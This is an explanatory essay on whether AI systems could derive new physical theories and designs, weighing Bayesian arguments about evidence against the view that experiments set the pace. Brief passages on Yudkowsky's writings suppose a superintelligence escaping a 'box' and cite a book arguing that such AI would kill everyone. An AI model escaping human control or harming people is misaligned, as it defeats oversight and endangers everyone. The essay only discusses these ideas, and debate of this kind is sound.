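# Whether advanced AI could produce new physical theories and engineering designs for people to use

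## What is being asked of the AI

A physical theory is a set of principles and equations that can be used to predict the behaviour of many physical systems. Newton's law of gravity, for example, describes both the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon. An engineering design is a specification of something to build, meant to do a stated job under known laws. People have always produced both, and for some decades computers have helped with the arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much more than arithmetic, and some of the people who build them expect them to produce theories and designs on request. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a later model would show general intelligence if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's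 *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would fit gravity together with quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles.

Such a theory would have to go beyond known physics, which consists of general relativity and the Standard Model. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The Standard Model covers the known particles and the other forces between them. Both count as known only within the range that experimenters have tested, and requests to an AI system differ mainly in how far they go beyond that range.

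### A design, an equation, a theory

Suppose a household wants a better Wi-Fi signal in the attic and asks an AI to design a new router antenna. The laws of electromagnetism already determine how any given piece of metal will radiate, so the AI only has to find a shape that fits inside the router's case and sends enough power upwards. This is a request for a design within known physics. A successful design must pass both verification and validation, which engineers treat separately. Verification means checking that the design meets its specification, for instance by simulating the antenna and comparing its output with the specified figures. Validation means checking in the real world that the design is right for its purpose, here by installing the antenna and measuring the signal in the attic. An antenna can pass the simulation and still give a poor signal because the specification didn't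 account for a water tank in the way.

Another kind of request is for a new equation inside an accepted framework. For example, a cook may want to know how long a pot of soup takes to cool. The physics of heat is well established, but a full calculation of the moving soup, the steam and the metal is laborious, so the cook would rather have a short formula that includes the volume and the lid. A formula based on measurements succeeds if it also fits pots that weren't used to make it, over a stated range and with few adjustable constants, while a formula derived from the accepted theory succeeds if the derivation is correct. The physicist Andrew Strominger made this kind of request in early 2026, about the particles that bind atomic nuclei. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how he picked a problem that his collaborators had failed to solve but understood well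 enough to state clearly. A posed problem is a question stated precisely enough that someone can check the answer.

Newton explained a dropped cup's fall as the effect of a force between masses. Einstein said that the Earth curves space and time, and the cup follows the curvature. Neither explanation settles how gravity works on the quantum scale, so asking an AI system to explain that means asking for a new fundamental theory. Such a request has no specification to meet, and people often don't agree on the question either.

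Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics along similar lines: new solutions and devices, such as antennas; new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion; and new mathematical frameworks or principles, such as calculus. Their table of AI achievements has a question mark for the last category. They acknowledge that the categories are not sharply divided. They count the Standard Model as new equations, though many people would call it a fundamental theory. The first exact solution of Einstein's equations is formally just a solution, yet it led physicists to black holes. Requests can also be hard to classify. A person who asks for a faster-than-light ship seems to want a machine, but may need a new theory before anyone can build it.

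### What makes one theory better than another

A theory improves on its rival if it fits the old data with fewer adjustable parameters, makes novel predictions, and passes tests of those predictions. A novel prediction is one that nobody used to build the theory and that could turn out false. General relativity is the standard example, partly because its numbers are simple.

Mercury moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slowly forward. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) a century of the shift, as seen from Earth, to the slow swing of the Earth's axis, and about 532 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 43 or so.

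The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who uncovered the discrepancy in the nineteenth century, suspected an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, which people named Vulcan. This was reasonable, since similar reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. But a theorist could set Vulcan's mass and distance to whatever values would account for the discrepancy. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) recounts that eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 went partly to look for the planet. Nobody ever found credible evidence of it.

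Einstein (1915), in *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, got the missing amount from his new equations without a planet. In each revolution, he found, the perihelion advances by an angle (in radians) of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{24\pi^3 a^2}{T^2 c^2 (1-e^2)}$$

where *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, *T* the time of one revolution, *c* the speed of light and *e* a measure of how stretched the ellipse is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all four for other reasons, so there was nothing left to tune. For Mercury the angle is about a tenth of an arcsecond. The planet completes some 415 revolutions a century, and the total is 43 arcseconds, against an observed discrepancy of 45, give or take 5. The agreement was narrower than the legend suggests. For the Earth and Mars, astronomers of the day assigned unexplained advances of 11 and 9 arcseconds, while Einstein's formula gave 4 and 1. He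 allowed that only Mercury's case was really established.

Philosophers have argued over how much credit a theory earns for explaining a number that was already known. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) counts Mercury as real confirmation because Einstein derived its motion, as he put it, "without any guiding hypotheses". But Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) uses a surviving manuscript to show that Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had already run the calculation in 1913, on a draft of the theory that accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein did not publicize this result and kept working on the draft. When he abandoned it in 1915, he listed the 18 among his reasons. So Mercury had some influence on which equations he chose, though it fixed no number inside them. Janssen and Renn think it was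 rational for him to keep the draft, because one that fell short might have been missing some further effect, whereas one that gave 1,800 arcseconds would have been ruled out. They acknowledge that if missing by more than half was tolerable in 1913, matching the figure exactly in 1915 seems to matter less.

Starlight offered a cleaner test. Light that grazes the Sun should bend slightly, and in 1911 Einstein put the angle at 0.875 arcseconds, the same value Newton's theory gives for a particle moving at the speed of light. Several teams set out for the Crimea to measure the bending at the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war and bad weather stopped them. The figure they would have tested was wrong. In *Perihelion Motion of Mercury* Einstein announced that the full theory doubles the bending, to about 1.75 arcseconds, because space is curved near the Sun and the curvature adds as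 much bending as the Newtonian effect. His prediction was now twice Newton's, and no one had yet measured the bending. Einstein could not adjust the figure afterwards, because the theory had no free parameters, a point that Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, note he often stressed.

Two British expeditions photographed the stars around the darkened Sun on 29 May 1919 and compared the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. Clouds left Arthur Eddington's party on the island of Principe with only two usable photographs out of sixteen. These gave a deflection of 1.60 arcseconds with an error of 0.31, which would have been weak evidence on its own. The party at Sobral in Brazil got 1.98 arcseconds with an error of 0.12 from its better telescope. The Sobral figure differs from the Newtonian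 value by about nine times its error and from Einstein's by about twice its error.

The astronomers discarded a third set of plates, from another telescope at Sobral, because the instrument had gone out of focus. Those plates alone could suggest a value at odds with Einstein's. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias, and popular books repeated the charge. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reworked the data and concluded that the 1919 analysis was sound and the 1980 one was not. In 1979, astronomers at Greenwich had remeasured the discarded plates with modern equipment and got 1.55, with an error of 0.34, which is compatible with general relativity.

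*Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) states that the eclipse measurements ruled out both no bending and the Newtonian amount, but left general relativity as a theory that might be correct. Later tests slowly strengthened the case. An American team in Australia measured 1.72 arcseconds at the 1922 eclipse, but eclipse measurements hardly improved over the next four decades. Radio telescopes began to measure the bending precisely in the late 1960s, and Will puts the agreement with general relativity at hundredths to thousandths of a percent.

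### A theorem about a theory is not a test of it

Einstein's 1913 draft of general relativity and his finished theory of 1915 clearly show the difference between mathematics and physics. The draft equations imply that Mercury's orbit should advance by an extra 18 arcseconds a century, while the final equations imply 43. Both derivations are mathematically sound, so it took telescope observations to show which equations describe the planet's orbit.

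Proof cannot replace measurement even when a theory is consistent and successful. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival to general relativity that, by Will's account, correctly predicted the bending of light and the orbits of the planets without curved space. The two theories differed in one prediction. General relativity implies that light loses frequency as it climbs away from a mass, while Whitehead's theory implied no such shift. Reliable measurements of the shift came only in 1960, when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka compared gamma rays at the top and bottom of a tower at Harvard.

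This matters more now that AI systems are good at proofs. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's Claude AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. A correct proof settles a mathematical question, and a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer checks every step, gives even more assurance. But it establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Shalyt and colleagues observe that Lean cannot detect when the assumptions themselves need replacing. Proofs still help physicists a great deal, because they expose contradictions and show experimenters what a theory implies, but they cannot replace measurement. For example, a preprint of 25 November 2026, in which an OpenAI physicist used the company's GPT-6 Astra model to work on quantum gravity, contains 54 pages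 of argument but so far, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, nothing that anyone could measure.

A physicist writing in Science 2.0 in November 2026 adds a difficulty that Einstein did not face. When a model is trained on most of the scientific literature, its training data probably include the known anomalies, and its developers may not be able to say which. If the model produces a theory that explains one of them, the match proves little. The physicist would be persuaded if the developers published a numerical prediction, with its uncertainty, before the data existed.

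### What AI can do in late 2026, and where opinion divides

The most capable systems are AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment and work through many steps alone. They are already excellent at posed problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent solved 49 of them for an average of under three dollars each. AI systems do much worse on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) drew 82 of these from the mathematics and theoretical physics literature, and the best system solved 14 percent, according to four AI judges. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Claude runs an experiment on a rubidium atom in a laboratory at Yale,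 choosing the laser pulses and collecting the data overnight.

People who agree on all this still expect very different things from AI. Some think a system that reasons well enough could make a great deal of progress using evidence people have already collected. Others think the speed of experiments limits progress because, as the New York Times article reprinted in UDN's *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* puts it, neither people nor AI can make significant breakthroughs "through 'thinking' alone". Shalyt and colleagues hold that AI answers questions well but does not yet pose the important ones. Still others expect the large gains to come from designs within known physics, whatever happens in fundamental theory.

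Much of the disagreement is about how much of the necessary evidence already exists. Optimists can point to the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, which had been on record for half a century before Einstein explained them. The starlight measurements, however, did not exist until people sailed to the tropics to make them. People also disagree about whether an AI system can frame questions as well as answer them, since no astronomer had posed Mercury's motion as a problem about the shape of space. Another disagreement is whether any useful new laws remain to be found. Einstein's correction to Mercury's orbit is a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution, and it is hard to name a machine of 1915 that it would have improved. Finally, people disagree about whether they could check an AI's results. The 1919 check took two expeditions and months of work on photographic plates,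 even though Eddington had already studied the theory closely enough to write a report on it.

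## The view that reasoning over existing evidence could go very far

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has made the boldest case that a good enough reasoner would need very little new evidence. He made it in blog posts in 2007 and 2008 to warn that locking a machine in a room with one camera would not make it safe if it could work out a great deal from almost nothing.

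Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star a second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. The flickering stops after a month and a half. People have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and they work out that it is a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the second, physicists are confident that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and they write down laws for how the objects move. The third picture forces a major revision of those laws, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. In this story, the people of Earth stand for an AI system, and the aliens sending the pictures, who are slow and rather dim, stand for us.

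Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligent reasoner with a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, a post from the same spring, he outlines the steps. The reasoner sees that the distance fallen grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and arrives at Newton's laws. It finds it suspicious that Newton's gravity acts across empty space, so it looks for a law that works locally and has a speed limit. That leads it to think general relativity "might be worth testing". He claims only that the reasoner would think of the theory, not that it would know the theory is true.

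### Evidence counted in bits

Suppose somebody has left a parcel in one of a million numbered lockers and will answer only yes-or-no questions about which one. A good question, such as whether the number is above 500,000, rules out half the lockers. Twenty such questions are enough to find the parcel, because halving a million twenty times leaves about one. Each answer gives one bit of information, so picking one possibility out of a million takes about 20 bits. Picking one out of a hundred million takes about 27.

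Scientific evidence rarely rules anything out so cleanly. It makes some theories more probable and others less, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the amount:

$$\log_2(\text{new odds on } H) = \log_2(\text{old odds on } H) + \log_2\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis and *D* is the data, and the last term is the number of bits that the data contribute. Data that are eight times as probable if *H* is true as if it is false contribute three bits, while data that are equally probable either way contribute none, however large the dataset is.

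In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky used this arithmetic to defend a remark by Einstein. As he tells it, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory, and Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky supposes that there are a hundred million equations a physicist might write down for gravity. A test that only one wrong theory in a million can pass provides about 20 bits of evidence and would still leave about a hundred candidates. Einstein therefore needed about 27 bits just to single out the right equations for consideration. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein probably had more than enough evidence to believe the theory too, since it would be an odd coincidence if he had only just enough to think of it.

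An early commenter objected that most theorists believe they are right and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. This is a fair point, since a guess can be right without evidence. If a hundred million physicists each picked an equation at random, one of them might well be right but would have no good reason to be confident. Yudkowsky answers in a later post that Einstein was right several times in a row. He also warns there that people remember those who first reached the truth from scanty evidence and forget the others who tried.

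The last step in the argument is that people waste nearly all the evidence they have. Yudkowsky notes that, in theory, one bit of evidence can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on every observation. No real computer could carry it out, but it shows the upper limit on what can be learned from evidence. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed that a program stating general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, while a photograph can take up a couple of megabytes.

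### Where Einstein's evidence came from

If a wrong theory could have put the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion anywhere between zero and 1,800 arcseconds a century, it would have landed within 5 arcseconds of the observed 45 about once in 180 tries. By this rough estimate, the match provides seven or eight bits of evidence, far short of 27.

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that most of the rest of the evidence Einstein used to find general relativity came from the other laws of physics. Einstein believed that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and he had already reworked the laws of motion to fit. He then wanted something similar to hold for acceleration. He also wanted the new law to conserve energy and momentum, and to explain why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Few equations meet all these demands. Yudkowsky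 says Einstein had learned the "character of physical law" and used it to predict a law that nobody had seen. He imagines another Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction for Mercury, another for clocks in aeroplanes and so on, until somebody notices that a single simple equation covers them all. He thinks those physicists would insist that nobody could have found the equation from Mercury alone.

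Yudkowsky went too far in one respect when he wrote that Einstein had finished his years of armchair reasoning without a mistake that evidence had to correct. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reminded him of Einstein's detour from 1913 to 1915, which ended partly because the draft theory gave a poor figure for Mercury. Yudkowsky replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence. A good part of the argument still stands. Principles took Einstein from a vast number of possible equations to a handful, and an old measurement helped him choose among those. Seven or eight bits of evidence are enough for that choice.

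### Whether anyone needed the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that general relativity was "clearly correct" before 1919 because it already accounted for Mercury's orbit. They argue that scientists count only new observations because people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. A reasoner without these faults could give old data their full weight.

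This is mathematically correct, because Bayes' rule has no term for the date of a measurement. The date matters when a theorist may have adjusted the theory to fit a known result. Einstein had no adjustable number to change, even if Mercury's orbit had helped persuade him to abandon his earlier draft of the theory.

The word "clearly" is harder to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares say that eight years passed before the theory was tested, but that is true only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published an angle for the bending of starlight that was half the correct one. The finished theory was tested after three and a half years. If the 1914 expeditions had succeeded, they would probably have contradicted the 1911 angle, even though Einstein had reasoned carefully to reach it.

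The old evidence also didn't separate general relativity from every possible rival. Whitehead's theory made the same predictions as Einstein's for Mercury's orbit and for the bending of starlight observed during the eclipse, so neither test could favor one theory over the other. A physicist in the 1920s could still have preferred Einstein's theory as the more natural one, and would have been right, but no reliable measurement of the time could distinguish the two.

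The eclipse was, however, strong evidence against Newton. The later reworking of the data contradicts Yudkowsky's claim in *Einstein's Speed* that the 1919 measurement had favoured Einstein "essentially by luck". The stated error of the better Sobral telescope is a "probable error", the margin within which half of all measurements should fall. Taken at face value, the telescope's result is worth about 27 bits in favour of Einstein's figure over the Newtonian one. Telescopes go wrong in ways that astronomers don't notice, so the result shouldn't be taken quite at face value, but a cautious reader could halve the number of bits and still have considerable evidence.

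### Finding a quicker test

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that a fast thinker could do without experiments. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of it now spent in the shop. A clever shopper would then look for ways to shorten the time in the shop.

They list several ways to do so. Old data may already contain the answer, making a new test unnecessary. Many quick, unreliable tests run side by side can replace one slow, reliable test. A researcher can also run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, which is worthwhile if the extra analysis takes little effort. An AI system might order a single bacterium with the genes to make a long list of drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. They cite the Human Genome Project as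 a precedent. People expected it to take fifteen years and cost 3 billion dollars, but it finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment.

They add that a designer can sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Their example is GPS satellites, which they say had two clock programs, one with Einstein's correction and one without.

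All of these save time, and engineers already use them. The amount of time saved depends on how many possibilities are left. Engineers can prepare a satellite for two theories by writing two clock programs, but they can't prepare one for a million theories. The fast test of general relativity in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, which compares clocks on satellites and takes less than a day, also assumes that the satellites already exist. None existed in 1915, and thinking faster would have shortened the work of building them by an amount that is hard to estimate.

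### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal disputed the webcam claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In it, titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn an enormous amount from the first few frames, including that the world contains solid objects that speed up as they fall, but argues that further frames quickly become less informative. Anyone who has seen twenty frames of a falling apple can predict the twenty-first, so it adds almost no information. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help either, since a photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative at 400 megapixels than at one.

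The film shows an apple accelerating downwards at a steady rate. Newton's gravity would produce that, but so would a camera aboard an accelerating rocket, a floor that pulls on everything, or a rule that objects simply speed up downwards. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, an extravagant assumption when simpler rules fit. Two apples in the same shot would seem to count further against his theory, because they fall side by side with no visible attraction. At half a metre apart, the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times harder.

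The form of the law of gravity would be just as hard to infer from webcam pictures. Over a fall of one metre, gravity that weakens with the square of the distance makes the acceleration grow by about three parts in ten million. The difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories at the Earth's surface is around one part in a billion. A webcam picture is perhaps a thousand pixels high, so both effects would be much smaller than a pixel. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity, so they contained no evidence for general relativity.

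Defenders replied with an argument about simplicity. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same fall to within the precision of the film, so the film gives no reason to prefer either. The choice then depends on which theory a reasoner would consider simpler beforehand, and Einstein's equations are short once somebody has the mathematics to write them. They are much harder to simulate on a computer, but that measures the work of using a law, not its length. titotal conceded that general relativity was arguably the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of an apple do not contain that knowledge. The defender then declined to defend the three-frame claim, which Yudkowsky's larger point does not need.

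Another reader argued that a complete explanation of a film has to cover the camera, the lighting and the apple as well as the law of gravity, and that these take up far more bits than the law does. An ideal reasoner might therefore save bits overall by choosing a cruder law that is easier to connect to the pixels. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post that some bits are irrelevant, since a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation. He and his critics differ on how common such bits are. In 2008, when a reader asked him for a proof of concept, he answered that an AI capable of passing the test would be too dangerous to try it on unless somebody had first solved the problem of making it friendly. The strong form of the claim therefore has no test that he would approve of.

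The dispute concerns a machine that has seen only the apple. Current AI systems start with most of what physicists have published, so for them the useful question is how much undiscovered physics could be found in existing records.

### Enough data, too much computing

Even if the records contain a law, it may take too long to extract. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, considered how hard it is to find the equation that drives a system's changes, even with complete snapshots of how every possible starting state has changed after a given time. The difficulty is similar to working out from a film how far a wheel has spun. If a spoke has moved a quarter turn between two frames, the wheel may have made a quarter turn, or one and a quarter, or five and a quarter. A complicated system is like having many such wheels, and only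 some combinations of turns correspond to a permissible equation.

"Extracting Dynamical Equations from Experimental Data Is NP Hard" shows that a certain kind of logic puzzle can be encoded as a snapshot, so that a permissible equation exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for finding equations would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle, the travelling salesman problem and thousands of similar problems. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists. Collecting more data would not remove this difficulty.

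The result applies to the hardest cases, and the accompanying method works well for systems with few components. Cubitt and colleagues also treat fundamental theories separately, because other considerations may narrow the form of their equations. Yudkowsky says Einstein exploited roughly this kind of constraint. The theorem is therefore a greater obstacle to finding an equation for a large, noisy system than to finding a successor to general relativity.

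Experiments with learning machines have so far supported this view less than its proponents hoped. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a 2009 blog post by SforSingularity, offered a program from Cornell University as the missing proof of concept. Given measurements of a moving mechanical system, the program found the quantities that stay constant as the system moves. A commenter, Silas Barta, replied that the researchers had chosen a system with heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, reduced the scene to a few variables, and told the program to look for constant quantities. This was like supplying 89 of the 90 bits and praising the program for finding the last one. Yudkowsky agreed with Barta and called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

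A more recent test avoided some of that help. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict orbits in solar systems outside its training data. They then gave it a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the force elsewhere, which it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Newton's law had generated every orbit in the training data, without noise, but training the network to predict the next position did not recover the law.

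This is evidence against the idea that a law will emerge from prediction alone, but weaker evidence against the idea that a system that reasons could find one. A current AI agent given the same orbits and asked to propose force laws and test them in code would very probably arrive at Newton's. But Newton's law would also have appeared thousands of times in its training data, so its success would be hard to interpret.

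### What would favour this view

The best evidence for this view would be a law, or a number that follows from one, that an AI system worked out from existing records and a later measurement confirmed. The system would have to commit to a single candidate. A list of fifty theories that all fit the old data would be evidence against the view, since it would mean that the records did not contain enough information to choose between them.

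One success could be luck, as that early commenter said of Einstein. Several in a row would be much harder to dismiss, provided the developers also published the failures. If each prediction could have fallen anywhere in a range a hundred times as wide as the measurement error, a correct prediction provides between six and seven bits of evidence. Three independent correct predictions provide about 20 bits, enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

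## The view that experiment sets the pace

A prediction counts as correct only after someone has made the measurement, and many measurements are slow. So some people who expect AI systems to reason extremely well still expect physics and engineering to speed up much less than the reasoning does.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He then asked what would limit such a system. He thinks intelligence stops helping once something else runs short, just as an air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

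Amodei names five things that could limit progress. First, experiments take time, because cells need days to grow and many experiments depend on the result of the one before. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collisions to choose between them, and Amodei doubts superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are too complex to predict, such as three stars pulling on one another, where a tiny error in the starting positions soon grows large. If the error grows tenfold every thousand years, measuring the positions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only three thousand years. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, he treats physical laws as absolute limits.

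Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, and his best evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often or more. CRISPR shows that a useful idea can go unnoticed for decades, but it is weaker evidence about fundamental physics, where the new tool is often an accelerator or a satellite and most of the expense is in building it.

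### What physicists say

The New York Times put the question to physicists in November 2026, soon after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, is hurrying to finish a piece of work so that its date will show she did it before an AI could have. Others were more cheerful, including Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises an AI start-up. According to a Bengali retelling of the article in the magazine Bigganchinta, he compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution, which made skyscrapers possible, and said physicists could now build intellectual ones.

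Levin's worry and Halverson's hope are both about writing theories. Physicists already have several conflicting theories that fit the known results. Only telescopes, accelerators and other experiments can show which are wrong, according to UDN's text of the article. The supply of theory papers is growing fast, and no collider or telescope has increased its output to match. From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30 percent more papers on high-energy theory to the field's main online archive than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent.

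The history of cosmology shows how long physicists can argue without data. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Brown*, Brown, a physicist who leads a team at Google DeepMind, says that a century ago people thought the universe was static, until Edwin Hubble and others saw distant galaxies moving away. Physicists then debated for decades whether the expansion would reverse or continue ever more slowly. In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars found that it is speeding up, which neither side had expected.

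Reasoning from Einstein's equations, Alexander Friedmann showed in 1922 that the universe could be expanding, several years before Hubble published his measurements. The equations also allowed other kinds of universe, so a perfect reasoner in 1922 could have listed the possibilities but could not have known which one it lived in.

### How much faster a project gets

Suppose a team spends ten months on a new material, six of them thinking (reading, planning, calculating and writing up) and four making and measuring samples. If an AI system did the thinking 100 times faster, that part would take less than two days. The laboratory work would still take four months, so the whole project would take a little over four months, about 2.5 times as fast as before.

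The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and the rule now bears his name. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s} = \frac{1}{0.4 + 0.006} \approx 2.5$$

If thinking took no time, the project would still be only 2.50 times as fast, rather than 2.46. To make it ten times as fast, the team would also have to cut its four months of laboratory work to about four weeks.

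How much an AI system speeds up research depends heavily on which tasks it can take over. Daniel Harlow, a theoretical physicist at MIT, told Understanding AI that he is about 95 percent done by the time he has a calculation to perform. If a machine did only his calculations, even instantly, his work would go about 5 percent faster. Checking the AI's work can also use up the time saved. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and draft a paper together. The draft took hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

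The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same. A faster thinker might need fewer of them or replace some with calculation, and much of the disagreement is about how many experiments could be avoided in these ways.

### Known equations that are too big to solve

Explaining ordinary materials requires no new physical law. Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, describes how electrons behave, and electrons largely determine whether a solid is hard, transparent or magnetic. In principle, an AI system could solve the equation for any proposed material and predict its properties without laboratory experiments.

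The obstacle is the size of the calculation. In a box divided into a grid with ten points in each direction, 1,000 in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Describing two takes a million, because the electrons repel each other and the calculation has to cover every combination of positions. Each further electron multiplies the total by 1,000. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers. That is more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so even a cleverer reasoner could not write them all down.

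Physicists therefore approximate. Their most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. The method would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term, which accounts for the way electrons avoid each other. Physicists use approximate formulas for that term, and the errors can be large. For example, silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, is about 1.1 electronvolts, but the simplest version of the theory gives about half that.

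A slower method called GW gets much closer, though it can still miss by several percent, even for a crystal as simple as diamond. Its computing time grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for the simpler method. Suppose a crystal with 100 electrons takes a minute by the simpler method and an hour by GW. With 10,000 electrons, which a designer might need to include a defect, the simpler method would take about two years and GW about 11,000 years.

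Even a perfect calculation would describe only an ideal crystal. A real sample contains impurities and strains that depend on how it was made, and the only way to identify them is to examine the sample.

This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a new material will work the first time just because a calculation predicts it, but little reason to avoid using calculations to narrow the search. A designer with 10,000 candidates can discard 9,000 with a rough method and 900 more with a better one, then make the remaining 100. AI systems may also find better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they could become for ordinary materials. Quantum computers may eventually handle some cases that present methods can't.

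### Experiments that AI systems run

The same limits apply differently in a laboratory that a machine can operate. Logan Wright of Yale designs experiments in which a computer controls every input and reads every output, then hands control to an AI model, which interacts with the world "through language and code only". In one of them, the rubidium experiment, Claude chooses the laser pulses. The News International reports that one night can produce a week's worth of human work, and that people can send in suggestions from a phone.

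The gain is large but well short of a hundredfold, even though the experiment suits a machine unusually well. An excited rubidium atom typically gives up its energy in less than a ten-millionth of a second, so the experiment involves very little waiting for the atom. Most of the time saved was probably time people had spent choosing the next pulse, adjusting the equipment and sleeping. People also had to build the apparatus first. The physicist writing in Science 2.0 sees no fundamental reason an AI system could not run experiments, but points out that machinists, engineers and technicians still make the detectors and keep them calibrated.

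Fast experiments are less common in chemistry and biology. Robots already mix and heat powders in automated materials laboratories such as A-Lab, but heating a sample in a furnace takes hours, while a laser pulse takes almost no time. Contropiano's *Come l'IA sta rimodellando la scoperta in matematica e fisica* (2026), an Italian translation of an article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes prototype AI scientists that still have to mix reagents, grow cells, wait for reactions and cope with noisy data. Mathematics and theoretical physics have far fewer such delays because their "experiments" are cheap and digital. This partly explains why AI systems have advanced fastest in those fields.

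### From a working design to a product in use

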